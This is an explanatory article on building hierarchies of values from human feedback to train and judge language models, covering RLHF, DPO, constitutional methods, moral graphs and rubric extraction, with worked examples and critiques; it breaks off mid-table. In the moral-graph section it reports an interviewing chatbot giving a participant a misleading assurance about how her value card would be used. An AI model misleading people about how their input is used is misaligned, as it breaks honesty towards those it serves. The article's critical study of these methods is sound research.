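# Building Hierarchies of Values from Human Feedback to Train AI Models

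## What a value hierarchy is and why one would build it

A value hierarchy is a set of written statements about what makes an answer good, arranged in levels. Broad values such as honesty or clarity are at the top, narrower statements are below them, and at the bottom are yes-or-no checks concrete enough for a person or a program to apply to a single answer. Developers of language models use these hierarchies to judge a model's answers or to train the model. Many of the hierarchies come from human feedback (choices between answers, written reasons, interviews), and their builders offer them as an alternative to the usual method of training a neural network directly on that feedback.

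### How models learn from choices

The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In ordinary reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error to increase a numerical reward, and an engineer has to write the formula for that reward. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a household robot. Nobody has a good formula for its reward, and a bad one can lead the system to collect reward through loopholes. RLHF replaces the formula with people's judgements. These can be rankings, corrections or comments in plain language, but for language models they are usually preference pairs, each consisting of a prompt, two answers and a record of which answer a person preferred.

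In an invented example, a user tells an assistant that she has taken a prescribed drug for some months, feels well, and wants to know whether to stop. Reply A is two short sentences in everyday words, and the first says she can stop if she feels well. Reply B is three paragraphs long. It begins with background, uses a pharmacological term without explaining it, says it cannot tell from her message what the drug is for or what dose she takes, and advises her to talk to her doctor or pharmacist before she changes anything. Most raters who compare the two pick B.

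To learn from many such pairs, developers need a bridge from choices to numbers. The standard bridge is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B))

Here r is a score for each answer, and sigmoid(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)) turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. If the two scores are equal, the formula gives 50%. If A scores one point higher, it has about a 73% chance of being the preferred answer, and if it scores three points higher, about 95%. The reward model is the neural network that produces r. Training adjusts its weights until the formula assigns high probability to the choices people made. Only the difference between scores matters, so adding the same amount to the score of every answer to a prompt changes no prediction, as Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) point out in *Direct Preference Optimization*.

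A second round of training then changes the answering model, the one that users talk to. It writes answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning shifts the answering model towards higher scores. A penalty discourages it from drifting far from where it started, because the reward model is accurate only on answers that resemble those it learned from. According to Kaufmann and colleagues, training the reward model separately lets a developer test it in isolation and use it to score new answers that no human has labelled.

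Rafailov and colleagues introduced direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the answering model directly on the preference pairs, without a separate reward model. It raises the probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the rejected one, relative to a frozen copy of the starting model. It makes the largest updates on pairs that the model currently ranks in the wrong order.

Both routes are direct fine-tuning, which adjusts a network's weights to fit the choices without anyone writing down what the choices had in common. This is normal in the research literature. For *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) read 94 papers on aligning AI with human values. They found that 82% treated preferences as a stand-in for values, 9% started from principles, and 79% never defined or described what a value is. The sample probably leans towards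 preferences, because the search followed citations from four well-known papers, three of them on training with human feedback, but 79% is still a large share.

### What a choice leaves out

A preference pair records which response a rater chose, but not why. The raters who picked B may have liked its advice to see a pharmacist or its admission of ignorance, or taken its three paragraphs as a sign of care, and the record would be the same in each case. *From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) illustrates the problem with a student who picks Brown University over Penn State. A human observer guesses that the student wants small classes or a liberal arts education, and never considers that Brown comes earlier in the alphabet. The standard Bradley-Terry model doesn't have this common sense built in, so it treats every difference between the two options as an equally plausible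 cause of the choice.

One way to try to get round this is to ask people what they care about. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) compares stated priorities with ratings in PRISM, a public dataset in which 1,396 participants said how much seven attributes of a response mattered to them and then rated 29,347 responses from 21 language models. When responses to the same prompt were compared, ratings were at least as strongly associated with length, formatting and the language of refusal, none of which were in the survey, as with text-based proxies for the seven attributes. This suggests that a reward model fitted to such ratings could end up rewarding length. It does not show that people misreport their priorities, because the proxies may be crude, and the reasons participants gave for their choices did track the attributes as they perceived them. Written feedback seems more promising,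 because it carried information that the survey answers lacked. Participants who had asked for shorter answers, even in earlier conversations, gave length less weight in their ratings.

If nobody recorded the reason for a choice at the time, recovering it takes guesswork. *Debiasing Online Preference Learning via Preference Feature Preservation* (2025) describes a procedure that makes the guesswork explicit. It prompts a language model to infer the feature that likely decided each human choice along five dimensions, such as style or harmlessness. Each dimension has five options, which for style include clarity and conciseness. The guesses may well be good, but the preference pair contains nothing to check them against.

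The other complaint is that people cannot read the standards a reward model has learned, because they are stored in its weights. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, call RLHF very difficult to audit because it is so unclear how any one comparison influences what the answering model later writes. Wojtowicz and colleagues add that people cannot contest or correct what they cannot inspect. If the reward model has learned from pairs like the one above that long medical answers are good, there is no written rule for people to delete.

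Developers can now read preference data to some extent. *Anatomy of Post-Training*, a 2026 paper on interpretability (the study of what goes on inside a network), describes a pipeline that sorts the data into topics and ranks the concepts that the labels select for or against within each. A developer could use it to find out whether the labels favor longer answers everywhere or only where a question needs one. The pipeline produces a hypothesis about what a model would learn from the data, and someone still needs a standard for judging whether the model should learn it.

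Readable standards have their own drawback, because they capture only part of how options differ. The method of Wojtowicz and colleagues finds ten or fifteen named dimensions for a type of choice and ties each name to a direction in a network's internal representation. The named dimensions captured roughly 14–17% of the variation between options for moral dilemmas, films and wines, but 6% for answers written by language models. Much of the remaining variation may be irrelevant to which option is better. In two experiments with about 450 people each, one on dilemmas and one on films, steering the preference model towards the named dimensions made it better at predicting new choices. Wojtowicz and colleagues ran no such experiment on language models' answers, where the named dimensions captured the least variation.

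### Lists, trees and graphs

The simplest way to write down a standard is as a list. A principle is a plain-language sentence stating what makes one answer better than another, and a constitution is a list of principles that a developer uses to judge or train a model. In constitutional AI, a method from Anthropic, a language model called a judge model compares answers using a prompt that contains the constitution, and its verdicts become synthetic preference pairs for fine-tuning. Klingefjord and colleagues note that this can take less human data than RLHF. They call what all these methods aim at an alignment target, meaning a data structure that can be turned into a training objective. A set of preference pairs and a constitution are both alignment targets, but only the constitution is practical for a person to read.

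The principles in a flat list tend to be vague, and several can apply to the same answer. Klingefjord and colleagues complain that nothing settles which should take precedence. In *Towards Better Value Principles for Large Language Model Alignment*, Xu, Yao and colleagues (2025) found a published list that told the model to give users up-to-date information but also said the model could not provide real-time information. Principles also vary widely in breadth. For example, "Be harmless" applies almost anywhere but settles little, while a rule from another collection, that it is rude to run the blender at five in the morning, settles only that one case.

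A hierarchy's levels let it hold both broad and narrow statements. In a tree, every statement except the topmost has exactly one parent, while in a graph a statement can have several. Builders differ in what they use a link to mean. Xu and colleagues arrange existing principles into a forest (a set of trees), placing a narrow principle under a broad one if it applies to a subset of the same situations and produces better answers there. Where two principles conflict, they keep the one with the better record and drop the other. In the moral graph of Klingefjord and colleagues, a link means that people judged one value wiser than another in a given context.

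In tests by Xu and colleagues, arranging principles in a hierarchy made models' answers only slightly safer. The share of safe answers from Vicuna-7B, a small open model, rose from 76.8% with no principles in its prompt to 96.2% with the relevant part of the hierarchy. But it reached 95.1% when they merged the source lists without a hierarchy and put only the relevant principles in the prompt. For Mistral-7B the gap was smaller, 98.3% with the hierarchy against 98.1% without it. Nearly all of the gain came from having relevant principles in the prompt. Both models are weak by present standards, and the researchers prompted them but didn't train them, so we can learn little about training from these results. They do suggest that the better argument for a hierarchy is that people can find their way around it and fix it.

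### From an abstract value to a concrete property

*A Computational Framework for Human Values* (Osman and d'Inverno, 2024) gives the most exact account of what the links in a value hierarchy mean. Its value taxonomy is a directed acyclic graph, in which links run one way and never form a loop. Label nodes hold a name, such as "fairness", and property nodes, which can appear only at the bottom, hold a condition that a computer can verify. A link from parent to child means that the parent is the more general concept. The taxonomy is a graph rather than a tree because a value like equal treatment belongs under both social justice and equality.

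Their example is uHelp, an app through which people find help with everyday tasks. For a community of single mothers, fairness meant balanced give and take, and the property was that nobody should ask for help more than she offers it. This property was useless to a community that supports older people, since older members mostly ask for help. That community took fairness to mean a balanced division of labour, and the property was that the distribution of tasks among volunteers should differ from an even split by less than a set threshold. Both groups would have agreed that they valued fairness. Their disagreement appears only in the properties at the bottom of the graph, which seems to me the strongest reason to include them.

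Choosing the property also takes trial and error. An earlier version for the single mothers counted how often a member was chosen to help. Members who volunteered but were never picked would have lost the right to ask for help, so counting offers is better. Osman and d'Inverno write that stakeholders agree on the labels but engineers have to define the properties, and the meaning can change in between. This happens in their own paper, where the printed formula requires the ratio of requests to offers to be greater than 1, which favours the members the rule was meant to restrain. A reader can catch this error because the rule is written out, whereas the same error in a reward model's weights would show only in its scores.

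Each node can also carry an importance, in their example a number from −1 to 1, and a parent's importance is the average of its children's. To score behaviour, they multiply how far it satisfies each property by that property's importance, then average the results. With satisfactions of 0.5 and 0.9 and importances of 1 and 0.5, the score is (0.5 + 0.45)/2 = 0.475. Only properties enter this average, so a value split into three properties contributes three terms instead of one. Whoever splits a value more finely can therefore give it more influence on the score without meaning to.

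The question about the prescribed drug has room for the same effect. Here are five checks under three headings, with the verdicts for the two replies:

| Heading | Check | Reply A | Reply B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clarity | Answers the question in the first sentence | Pass | Fail |
| Clarity | Uses no unexplained medical terms | Pass | Fail |
| Clarity | Takes no more than one paragraph | Pass | Fail |
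| Honesty | Says what it cannot know from the message | Fail | Pass |
| Safety | Advises talking to a doctor or pharmacist before any change | Fail | Pass |

Reply A passes three checks and Reply B passes two, yet most raters picked B. Choosing between them from the table requires a composition rule, which turns the results of many checks into one decision. The honesty check could also go under safety, since a reply that hides uncertainty about the dose is dangerous as well as misleading. Putting it in both places requires a graph, because a tree allows each check only one parent.

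### Where the values come from

According to Osman and d'Inverno, values can emerge from discussion with the people concerned, as with uHelp, or an institution can set them in advance, as the doctors' and firefighters' institutions did in the researchers' other projects. Work on language models takes both approaches. A developer can write a specification with a fixed order of priority, such as safety before honesty before clarity, or derive the principles from feedback, as *Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024) does from existing preference pairs.

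A hierarchy that claims to summarise people's choices is wrong if it fails to predict choices that its builder held back, and anyone with the data can test this. A developer's specification does not claim to summarise people's choices, so a survey of raters cannot refute it, though critics can call it unwise or show that the model does not follow it. In practice the two mix, because paid raters usually work under instructions that the developer's staff wrote, and a hierarchy built from their choices partly reflects those instructions.

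Some hierarchies have neither origin. *Values in the Wild* (2025) builds a four-level hierarchy from 3,307 values that Anthropic's assistant Claude expressed in real conversations. This hierarchy describes how a model behaves, and using it as a standard for how a model should behave would need a further argument.

### The steps of the work

Klingefjord and colleagues divide the task of aligning a model with human values into three stages: eliciting the values, reconciling them into an alignment target, and training the model on that target. For a hierarchy, it helps to divide the task into more stages.

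1. Gather the feedback. Raters compare the two replies about the drug, and ideally say why they chose as they did.
2. Extract principles from it, for example that a medical answer should send the user to a professional before she changes her treatment.
3. Group the principles under headings, and decide whether the admission of ignorance belongs to honesty, to safety or to both.
4. Compose the verdicts. A majority of checks would pick Reply A, while a rule that puts safety first would pick Reply B.
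5. Train on the result, either by fitting a reward model to the composed verdicts or by fine-tuning the answering model on them.
6. Audit both the hierarchy and the decisions it leads to, with human choices that played no part in building it.

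## Building from what people say they value

The most direct way to find out what people value is to ask them. Builders who do this start with interviews or written reasons and turn them into statements that a model can follow. They hope to learn what a record of choices leaves out, but they have to trust what people tell them.

### An interview about one hard case

Klingefjord and colleagues build their moral graph with a method called Moral Graph Elicitation, which starts from a question a user might ask a chatbot. Participants in their trial picked one of three: a Christian girl considering an abortion asks what to do, a parent asks how to make a ten-year-old behave, or a user asks what weapons the January 6 rioters used. A second chatbot, running on OpenAI's GPT-4, then asks the participant what the first should consider when it answers.

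People usually reply with a slogan, a rule or a goal, and the chatbot interviewing them tries to find the value behind it. If a participant offers a rule, the chatbot can ask what good thing the rule protects. If that doesn't help, it can ask about a time the participant lived by the value, or about someone they admire for living by it. These questions are meant to find out what the person paid attention to when choosing. Klingefjord and colleagues call the answers attentional policies, and they keep only those that matter to the person for their own sake. For example, someone picking a restaurant to meet an old friend needs it to be open and wants it to allow an intimate conversation. The person cherishes only the intimacy, so only that counts towards a value. They define a value as a set of such policies that people often use together in one kind of situation.

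The chatbot writes the result as a values card with a title, a short summary and a list of policies, and the participant can ask for edits. Separate cards can distinguish values that share a name. "Honesty" could yield one card about matching claims to evidence, another about wording things so that the listener doesn't misread them, and a third about speaking from the heart when it is risky. The policies on a card work much like checks. For example, the card about evidence includes acknowledging the limits of one's understanding, which Reply B does in the prescribed drug example but Reply A does not.

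In the trial, 97% of participants got a card. One published transcript shows how much the chatbot interviewer can shape that card. A participant who picked the abortion question first wrote that the girl in it should not have an abortion and would be committing murder if she did. The chatbot asked about the participant's own faith and past decisions, then produced a card called "Religious Adherence", about helping users keep to their religious beliefs. She accepted it only for Christian users, because encouraging a Muslim or a Buddhist in their faith would violate hers. The chatbot assured her that the card would not guide conversations with all users and asked again. She said no. It asked once more, she answered "Yes but only with fellow Christians", and it thanked her and ended the interview. The transcript shows no revised card that includes her condition. The assurance was also misleading,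 because the exercise was meant to build a shared target for a model that serves everybody.

Klingefjord and colleagues treat this interview as a success. They think many conflicts over values are illusory, because people argue in slogans and would recognise each other's underlying concerns if they saw them. This is plausible for the parent who wants discipline and the parent who wants curiosity. But the participant's belief that abortion kills a child is a claim about a third party, and a card that lists what somebody pays attention to can't record it. The card would also omit an opponent's belief that the girl's freedom settles the matter. Some of the agreement the method finds between the two sides may therefore arise because the cards leave out what they disagree about.

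### From cards to a ranked graph

Many participants describe nearly the same value, so the software merges duplicates. Before it shows a new card, it looks for existing cards with similar policies by comparing their embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. A prompted language model then decides whether two cards match. The written criteria are strict. People following either card must attend to exactly the same things, and each card's author must feel that the other card fully captures their concern. If the cards match, the participant sees the existing card and says how well it fits. Otherwise, the new card joins the pool. When the researchers checked afterwards, 95% of participants felt that their merged card represented them well. The trial ended with 85 cards from 500 people.

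To determine which card should guide an answer, participants judge which of two values is wiser in a given context, such as advising someone in distress. Value A counts as wiser than value B for a person if, once they have learned to choose by A, they no longer need B in that context, because A clarifies what was important about B or balances it with other concerns.

Few people could apply that definition without preparation, so GPT-4 writes a short story about a fictional person who moves from one value to the other. In one story, a parent who relied on discipline realises that its purpose was achievement and personal growth, and that curiosity can drive these better. Each participant reads three stories and says whether the person became wiser, or answers "not sure". If most say yes and few think the reverse, the graph gains a link, or edge, from discipline to curiosity. Participants saw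 neither curiosity nor a healthy family environment as the better value, so those two cards have no edge between them.

To rank the cards, Klingefjord and colleagues use PageRank, an algorithm best known for ranking web pages. A card scores highly if other high-scoring cards point to it. In its usual form the score is

score(v) = (1 − d)/N + d × Σ score(u)/links(u)

where the sum runs over every card u with an edge to v, links(u) is the number of edges leaving u, N is the number of cards and d is usually 0.85. Suppose that participants judge A wiser than B, and D wiser than A. A and D have one incoming edge each, so counting edges gives a tie. PageRank gives B, A and D scores of about 0.18, 0.34 and 0.47, if D, which has no outgoing edge, shares its score equally among all three. D comes out ahead because part of B's score reaches it through A. This assumes that people who prefer D to A and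 A to B would also prefer D to B, which the researchers say needs more study.

The finished graph had 100 edges. With three stories each, 500 people can cast at most 1,500 votes, or about 15 per edge. The 85 cards can form 3,570 pairs, and GPT-4 decided which were worth a story. The Meaning Alignment Institute's *OpenAI x DFT*, an earlier report on the same trial from the researchers' own organisation, reports that 71 candidate edges had enough votes and that only two were dropped because voters disagreed about the direction. That is little disagreement for such divisive questions. However, each voter had just read a story written to make one direction look like a gain in wisdom, and Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how far a convincing story can sway people. Showing half the voters a story that runs the opposite way would do much to show how large this effect is.

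### The trial with 500 Americans

The participants matched the US population in age, sex and political affiliation, and half finished within 15 minutes. Klingefjord and colleagues judged the resulting graph by six criteria they think any alignment target should meet. The first three in the table concern how well the target steers a model, and the last three concern whether the public could accept it.

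| Criterion | What it requires | Evidence from the trial |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-grained | The target gives specific guidance for specific situations | Every edge names a context, and every card lists what to attend to |
| Generalizable | Its values carry over to new situations | Participants endorsed cards from other questions as often as cards from their own (38.3% and 38.2%) |
| Scalable | More participants produce wiser values | A value common among women who had faced the abortion decision rose to the top as votes came in |
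| Robust | A resourceful outsider cannot easily sway the target | People who opened with slogans felt as well represented as everyone else |
| Legitimate | The people affected recognise and endorse the values | 89.1% felt well represented, and 89% called the graph fair |
| Auditable | People can inspect the target and see which values shaped an answer | Each top-ranked card leads back to individual interviews |

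Some of this evidence is thin. The software chose which cards to show partly for their similarity to the participant's own card, which may explain why people endorsed cards from other questions about as often as cards from the same question. The scalability result concerns one card for one question. A prompted model found 60 conversations in which the participant had had or considered an abortion, and the card, "Informed Autonomy", came up in 22% of them, or about 13. It rose under PageRank and fell slightly under a direct vote count, as the researchers hoped, but one case is too few to support a general claim about wisdom. The robustness test covered sincere people with strong opinions, but it didn't include anyone trying to rig the graph.

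The 89% who called the graph fair answered a narrower question than the paper's abstract suggests. They saw their own value beside two neighbours, one voted wiser and one less wise, and were asked whether its position was fair. An appendix makes a much stronger claim, describing the same figure as the share of people with a "less wise" value who endorsed the winning value over their own. Under either description, participants were not asked to assess all 85 cards.

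The 89.1% can be compared with results from two other samples of 300 Americans, who used Pol.is, a platform where people vote on each other's short statements. The interviews scored higher on every relevant question. Interviews therefore seem better than short statements at making people feel heard, although talking to a patient chatbot might have that effect regardless of how the answers were used. No participant had used a model trained on the graph, and the Meaning Alignment Institute expected satisfaction to fall once moral graphs had real consequences that some people disliked.

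Klingefjord and colleagues left training a model for later work, and nobody seems to have published a model trained on a moral graph elicited from people. A project list from the Meaning Alignment Institute describes the next step as fine-tuning on a large synthetic graph. In 2024 the institute released *WiseLLama-8B*, a fine-tuned version of Meta's small open model Llama 3.1 8B. Its training conversations were also synthetic. A chain of prompts identified what deserved attention in each situation, and the model learned to tag parts of its replies with those considerations. Klingefjord promised an academic paper on the project's grant page, *Wise AI*, but the model's documentation says there is none. The 500 interviews have therefore produced a target that people like, but whether it improves a model is still unknown.

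### Adding reasons to choices

Grounded Constitutional AI avoids the interview by using text that people have already written. In *Beyond Preferences*, Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues (2026) built it as an extension of Inverse Constitutional AI, in which a language model guesses principles from people's choices alone. In their example of how such guesses go wrong, a user writes, "I have a flurk in my glooben!" One reply apologises for not speaking the language and asks for English. The other, longer reply names the two words it doesn't understand and asks for context. The rater preferred the longer reply. From that choice alone, a model might conclude that raters like detail, but the rater wrote that the short reply was snarky and dismissive.

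Reasons like this one also miss some values. Current models rarely produce abuse or dangerous advice in ordinary conversation, so raters rarely have reason to object to them. Bell and colleagues therefore add a second source, the PRISM survey, in which participants described the principles an AI should follow whatever its task. Words connected with fairness appeared in 11.5% of those statements, but in only 0.7% of the annotations in HelpSteer2, the public dataset that supplied the choices and reasons. For safety, the figures were 10.7% and 2.5%.

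A language model first rewrites each reason or statement as one or more general principles. Software then groups principles with similar embeddings, using a method for the survey statements that tries to keep distinct groups of values represented. For each cluster, a language model summarises the five principles nearest the centre. To score a principle that came from raters' reasons, another prompted model applies it to the preference pairs and abstains where it is irrelevant:

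score = correct verdicts / (all verdicts + 9)

This score is precision with a penalty for principles that rarely apply. A principle that is right on all three of its pairs scores 3/12, or 0.25, while one that is right on 90 of 120 pairs scores about 0.70.

The survey statements have no choices attached, so Bell and colleagues rank their clusters by how tightly grouped their members are. This is a weak proxy for consensus, because a few people who used similar words form a tight cluster whether or not anyone else agrees with them. The researchers warn against reading either score as public support, and say developers should check a constitution with the people concerned before using it. The top five principles from each source form a flat list of ten.

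In a survey, 51 people compared this list, the grounded constitution, with one that Inverse Constitutional AI had derived from the HelpSteer2 choices alone. For their own use, 41 preferred the grounded constitution and 10 preferred the other. The split was 40 to 10, with one tie, for governing AI across the US population, and 43 to 2, with six ties, for moral grounding. The margins were smaller on whether a diverse community could accept the constitution (25 to 10) and whether its principles were consistent with each other (25 to 9). The published win rates for these two questions, 71% and 74%, leave out 16 ties each. With ties counted, about half the participants rated the grounded constitution higher.

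When another 50 people rated principles one at a time, the grounded constitution's advantage disappeared. The only significant difference was on fairness, where the principles from choices alone scored 4.33 out of 5 against 4.08. Bell and colleagues conclude that a constitution is more than the sum of its parts. People who see a whole list may simply notice what is missing from it. Those who said they valued safety, ethics or fairness all preferred the grounded constitution, and one of them said the other constitution was more about style.

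This makes it hard to attribute the result to the raters' reasons. Unlike its rival, the grounded constitution uses those reasons, but it also takes half of its principles from a survey that the rival does not use. Ethics, safety and fairness are much more common in that survey, and its general statements probably account for most of the result. A third constitution, built only from the HelpSteer2 reasons, would show how much the reasons add.

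Bell and colleagues also fine-tuned Mistral-7B on each constitution. Each model learned first from critiques and revisions of answers under the principles, then from AI-generated preference pairs through DPO. The two models did about equally well on a standard test of knowledge (62.4% for the grounded version and 62.1% for the other) and on a test of social bias. But on 100 prompts designed to provoke harmful answers, the researchers found harmful or violent suggestions in 11% of the grounded model's replies and 37% of the other's, and attempts to reduce harm or redirect the user in 75% and 37%. They coded the replies themselves and trained only one model per constitution, so the exact sizes of these differences are uncertain. The gap still suggests that when a topic is missing from the feedback, the trained model can fail to learn how to handle it.

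### Public input on OpenAI's rules

OpenAI's exercise started from its existing Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) mentions earlier pilot studies of public opinion on it. About 1,000 people living in 19 countries took part in *Collective alignment* (2025). Roughly a third lived in the United States, and all could read English. Without reading the Spec, each participant reviewed 5 to 20 prompts on which people might reasonably disagree, ranked four answers to each, and explained the ranking, in their native language if they wished. Participants also scored ready-made criteria and wrote their own.

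To find where the Spec departed from these rankings, OpenAI had a judge model, the Model Spec Ranker, use it to rank the same answers. The judge and the participants agreed about 80% of the time, and their disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. The 80% figure is hard to interpret without knowing how often two participants agree with each other. OpenAI also concedes that the judge's earlier training on data related to human preferences probably influenced how it interpreted the Spec, so some of the agreement may come from that training and would have appeared under different rules.

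OpenAI then turned the disagreements into proposed rules in two ways. In the automated method, a reasoning model read the rankings and explanations, suggested changes to the Spec, and kept those that made the judge agree more with the participants. In the researcher-led method, a researcher read the feedback and drafted changes, and a model checked whether the participants' explanations supported them. In one conversation, the researcher inferred that participants would want the assistant to pick up on indirect signs of suicidal intent, and the automated method missed this. But a researcher could not read all the feedback if many more people took part.

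OpenAI staff made the final decisions. They weighed each proposal against safety policy, product plans and risks that a participant looking at one prompt would not see, and they were less willing to change the rules that rank highest in the Spec. They adopted some proposals, deferred others and rejected the rest. According to OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a vendor's summary, one adopted change clarified the wording on political content. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), a news summary, lists two proposals that OpenAI rejected: allowing political content tailored to particular audiences, and allowing erotica for consenting adults. Rejecting the first is defensible, because the risk of targeted political persuasion on a large scale is not visible in a single prompt. Still, the participants' rankings can show only that many people think a rule is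 wrong, not whether they would accept its replacement, because OpenAI did not take its final wording back to them.

### The price of asking

Asking people takes a lot of their time. At about 15 minutes each, the 500 Americans spent roughly 125 hours on three questions, and a deployed model faces far more than three kinds of situation. Using reasons that raters have already written, as in HelpSteer2, takes less additional time, but the raters still had to spend time writing them.

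In all three projects, a language model also processes what people said in order to produce or apply the resulting rule. Depending on the project, it phrases the cards, decides which ones match, condenses the reasons or ranks answers according to the Spec. A model that interviews people may even change the values it is supposed to record. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) reports that short conversations can do this. A sensible check would be to have two different models interview similar groups of people and see whether they produce the same cards.

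People also may not live by the values they profess. The interview asks about past decisions partly for this reason, and Klingefjord and colleagues argue that it is harder to describe a value in detail if you have never practised it. That seems right, but nobody checks whether the stories are true. The link between PRISM ratings and response length is a reason to worry about the gap between what people say they value and how they act.

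How much the gap between people's stated values and their choices matters depends on what the hierarchy is for. Someone might choose long answers out of habit but sincerely want short ones, and a developer could reasonably follow the stated wish. But a hierarchy meant to summarise choices has to predict them, and Bell and colleagues tested this only for the principles from raters' reasons. They ranked the survey principles by how closely the wording clustered, though they could have tested them on the same preference pairs.

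## Extracting principles from choices and compressing them

Builders who want to avoid the cost of asking people can have a language model guess the principles behind choices that raters have already made. Almost any single choice fits several principles, so the model can easily produce guesses, and the hard part is deciding which ones to keep.

### Working backwards from choices

*Inverse Constitutional AI* set out the basic method. It runs constitutional AI backwards, starting from the preferences. The task is to find a list of at most n principles that lets a judge model reproduce as many of them as possible. Nobody can try every possible list of sentences, so the researchers take a shortcut with five steps:

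1. **Propose.** A language model sees a preference pair, including which answer the rater preferred, and writes several principles that could explain the choice.
2. **Cluster.** Software groups principles that have similar embeddings.
3. **Subsample.** The software picks one principle at random from each group and drops the others.
4. **Test.** A language model applies each remaining principle to all the preference pairs. For each pair, it says which answer the principle favours or that the principle is not relevant.
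5. **Filter.** The software drops principles that are relevant to fewer than 10% of the pairs or that don't help to reproduce the choices. It ranks the rest by correct verdicts minus incorrect ones and keeps the top n.

The ranking in the last step favours broad principles. For example, a principle that gets 40 pairs right and 20 wrong would score 20, while one that gets 12 right and 1 wrong would score 11. The second ranks lower despite its higher precision (92% against 67%) because it applies to far fewer pairs.

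The most informative test used AlpacaEval, a public dataset of human choices, with every choice reversed. Capable judge models already agree with most ordinary human choices, so a constitution that restates those choices can't help much. When the choices are reversed, the judge has to follow the written principles against its own tendencies. The method extracted a constitution from 65 reversed pairs. Given this constitution, GPT-4o agreed with the reversed choices on 66% of another 65 pairs, compared with 27% without one. GPT-3.5 Turbo did no better than chance with the same principles, so a constitution's usefulness depends on the model applying it.

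The researchers also removed steps to test their effects. Removing testing and filtering lowered agreement on every dataset. Removing the steps that weed out near-duplicates had mixed effects, improving agreement on the reversed AlpacaEval choices. The researchers suspect that repetition reinforces a principle that goes against the judge model's tendencies. This raises doubts about later methods that treat repetition purely as waste.

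### How a weak principle displaces a better one

Steps 2 to 5 can only discard principles, not rewrite ones that are nearly right, so the quality of the final list depends on the first guesses. *Decoding Human Preferences in Alignment* (Henneking and Beger, 2025) found that many of these guesses fitted only the pair they came from. One was "Select the response that engages with the user's interest in Sahawiq" (a hot sauce).

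The random pick in step 3 makes this worse. Suppose a group contains the hot-sauce principle and a more useful one about engaging with whatever interests the user. Half the time, the software keeps the hot-sauce principle and discards the useful one. The filter then drops the hot-sauce principle too, because testing shows that it is irrelevant to nearly every other pair.

Henneking and Beger tried two improved versions. In the first, they ask for more general principles and keep the one closest to the centre of each group. In the second, they also group the preference pairs by how the two answers differ in content, style and sentiment before generating any principles. They then ask for principles that fit three similar pairs at once.

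These changes helped when the answers clearly differed in quality. Henneking and Beger tested them on UltraFeedback, a dataset of answers rated by GPT-4, keeping only pairs with ratings at least two points apart on a five-point scale. A judge model could reproduce 71.2% of held-out choices with the original method, and 73.8% and 76.2% with the two new versions. On unfiltered human choices about harmlessness, the three methods scored almost the same, at 60.65%, 60.55% and 60.75%. That was only about four points better than a constitution about irrelevant matters, such as preferring cats to dogs, which reached 56.6%. According to Henneking and Beger, the answers in the harmlessness dataset differ so subtly that people also struggle to infer which one the rater preferred.

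### Propose, verify, revise

*From Implicit Weights to Explicit Rubrics* (Xie, Huang and colleagues, October 2025) describes Auto-Rubric, a method from researchers at Alibaba and Ant Group that lets the language model correct a bad guess. The method loops over one preference pair at a time and trains neither a reward model nor an answering model.

The language model Qwen3-32B reads the pair and the rater's choice and proposes criteria, which are principles written for that pair. A judge model then ranks the two answers using only those criteria. If its ranking matches the rater's choice, the criteria go into a pool. If not, Qwen3-32B receives the failed criteria and an account of what went wrong, and writes new ones. It can revise the criteria up to ten times.

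In the prescribed drug example, the model might first propose that a good reply answers the question in its first sentence. A judge following this criterion would pick Reply A, but most raters picked Reply B, so the criterion fails. The model might then propose that a medical reply should tell the user to consult a professional before she changes her treatment. A judge following this criterion would pick Reply B, as most raters did, so it passes.

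On HelpSteer3, a public dataset of human choices, the share of pairs with passing criteria started at 86.1%, rose to 92.7% within the first few rounds and ended at 95.8%. On UltraFeedback, whose answers were rated by GPT-4, it started at 93.9% and ended at 99.2%. Xie and colleagues think the difference arises because GPT-4 rates answers more consistently than people do.

These pass rates are much weaker evidence than correct predictions would be, because the model knows which answer won when it writes the criteria. Repeated attempts can also let pairs pass by luck. If the criteria were meaningless and each attempt were a coin toss, 99.9% of pairs would still pass within ten attempts. The first-round rate is far above 50%, so the criteria clearly carry information, but luck on the retries could explain part of the rise from 86% to 96%.

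The loop also verifies each criterion only on the pair that produced it. *Inverse Constitutional AI* tests each surviving principle on the whole dataset, which catches overly narrow principles, such as those about hot sauce. Auto-Rubric can repair a criterion that fails on its own pair, but it has no equivalent test on the whole dataset, so a criterion that works only on its own pair still enters the pool.

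### Keeping criteria that add something new

The pool soon contains many criteria that mean nearly the same thing. After each batch of ten pairs, Auto-Rubric combines the new criteria with those it has kept so far and selects again from the whole pool. Xie and colleagues base the selection on the coding rate, a quantity from information theory that measures how much variety a set of vectors contains:

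C = ½ log det(I + EᵀE/(ε²n))

Here n is the number of criteria, and each column of E is the embedding of one criterion. EᵀE is a table of how similar each criterion is to every other. If all the embeddings have length 1, an entry is 1 for identical criteria and 0 for unrelated ones. I is the identity matrix, which has ones on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The determinant, det, reduces the table to one number, which is larger when the embeddings point in different directions. The tolerance ε controls how fine a difference counts, and Xie and colleagues set it to 0.5.

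With one criterion, ε²n is 0.25, so the formula gives C = ½ ln(1 + 4) = 0.805. With two unrelated criteria, ε²n is 0.5. The matrix then has 3s on its diagonal and 0s elsewhere, so its determinant is 9 and C is ½ ln 9 = 1.099. If the two criteria are identical, the 0s become 2s, the determinant falls to 9 − 4 = 5, and C is 0.805, the same as with one criterion.

| Criteria in the set | Determinant | C |
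|---|---|---|
| One | 5 | 0.805 |
| Two identical | 5 | 0.805 |
| Two unrelated | 9 | 1.099 |
| Two unrelated, plus a copy of one of them | 8.56 | 1.073 |
| Three unrelated | 12.70 | 1.271 |

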